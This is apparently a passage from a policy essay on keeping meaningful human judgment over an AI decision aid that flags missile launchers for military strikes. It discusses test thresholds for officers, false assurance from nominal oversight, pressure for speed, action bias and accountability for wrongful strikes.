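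A contract can, however, include several figures. Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed "if … then" rules, in which the "if" part covers the mission, the place and how the system will perform its task, and the "then" part states what a person must do. For the launcher aid, one rule might allow a single officer to approve a detection in open country by day, and another might require a second officer among buildings at night. Each setting with its own threshold needs its own trials, so a program that defined 20 settings would have too many to test. Three or four that differ in how likely a mistake is and what it would lead to would be more realistic.

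*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) points to another problem with requirements that focus on one officer. It argues that a hierarchy of control and a chain of decisions lead up to the use of an autonomous system, and it proposes replacing the term "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". The argument also applies to decision aids. Before a detection reaches the night shift, a commander has chosen the search area, a planner has set the confidence filter and somebody has decided how many officers to assign. Nearly all the judgment covered by the six requirements comes at the end of this chain. A program could add requirements for the earlier steps, such as requiring the software to show a commander how many more false detections a lower confidence filter would let through.

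### False assurance

The most serious objection is that a program could meet every requirement and become too confident. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in organisations, cites research in which mandatory human oversight gave false assurance because the reviewers could not do the checks. It also cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

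The paper's remedy is to measure the reviewer's success rate, or at least to state it openly as an assumption. A military program could do the same by reporting the result in full: "12 trained officers, using version 4.1 at 30 detections an hour, approved none of 120 false detections." A commander who wants to run the queue at 60 detections an hour could then see that the trial did not cover that pace, which would not be clear from a report that said only "compliant with human-judgment requirements."

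Bode (2025) argues in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that over decades of using air defence systems, loitering munitions and, more recently, AI decision aids, states gradually came to accept a reduced form of human control as appropriate without deliberately choosing it. People remained in the process, but their tasks became more complex and they had less time to perform them.

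Numerical requirements could make this worse. Suppose a pilot trial finds that officers under normal pressure approve 25 per cent of false detections, and the program sets the limit at 30 per cent so that the aid will pass. The program has then officially approved whatever officers were already doing. To avoid this, senior officials would have to set the limit before the trial, based on how many wrongful strikes they are prepared to risk, and explain their choice.

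To make human control more specific, Bode recommends that states clarify what the people involved are supposed to achieve, suggests distinguishing between levels of risk, and wants policymakers to make their ethical choices explicit. A published threshold would do some of this. But Bode lists several purposes a person in the process might serve: maintaining accountability, correcting the system's mistakes, acting as a fail-safe in an emergency, slowing decisions down and protecting human dignity. The fifth requirement measures only the correction of mistakes. No test result would satisfy someone who objects to any killing that begins with a software recommendation.

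### The cost of speed

Supporters of faster adoption can reply that delay also kills people, because a real launcher may fire while the officer studies last month's image. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI. Officials under that order may see a trial with 12 officers as another obstacle.

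There is also some evidence for accepting a few mistakes in return for better results overall. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of reviewers checking court cases against a list of requirements, found that they relied on some incorrect AI recommendations but caught most of them. They gained more accuracy by following good advice than they lost by following bad advice. This is a good argument for using the aid but a weaker one for dropping the limit on false approvals, because total accuracy gives the same weight to a missed launcher and a strike on a construction crew.

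The requirements already put some limit on delay, since officers may not reject more than 15 per cent of true detections. Under the same requirements, four officers could review 120 detections an hour, at 30 each, so the headquarters could keep up that pace by finding three more trained people. If it could not find them, a commander might order a faster pace during an attack, for a fixed period and under his or her own name. The Coons-Reed bill makes a comparable exception for operator-supervised weapons that intercept urgent or overwhelming attacks, although these weapons engage objects such as missiles.

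Bode's account of air defence suggests that such exceptions can become routine. People may also prefer to act when waiting would be wiser. Bode calls this action bias and cites Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, who wrote in 2024 about the harm unregulated decision aids do to civilians and the supposed "need" for speed. Testers could check for action bias by including detections for which the best response is to wait for another satellite pass. Action bias is one reason the fourth requirement makes postponing a detection as easy as approving it.

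### Quality and accountability

Even if the launcher aid meets all six requirements, an officer can still judge badly. The officer might spend 90 seconds on a detection, look at the earlier image, know that the aid is unreliable in towns, and approve the strike for a poor reason. The requirements give the officer only a fair opportunity to judge. The trial showed that such mistakes were rare among a group of officers in cases with known answers, but it could not show whether this decision was a good one in a case nobody had prepared. Selection, training, experience and supervision by other officers affect the quality of that decision more than any contract clause.

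Kelly's bill blurs the distinction between accountability and ability by defining "ultimate human responsibility" as the *ability* of a commander or operator to exercise informed human agency. A designer can provide that ability, but whether somebody must answer for a death depends on military law, orders and the chain of command. A commander remains responsible for a strike even if the software gave the officer no chance to understand it.

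The conditions do affect how fair it is to blame a particular person. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that attributing responsibility depends on whether people have effective control over the system. If the record of the crane strike shows that the earlier image was on the screen for two minutes and the officer gave "matches launcher" as the reason, investigators would have grounds to question the officer's judgment. If it shows that the image failed to load and 58 other entries were waiting, they should first ask who set that pace and who accepted the software.
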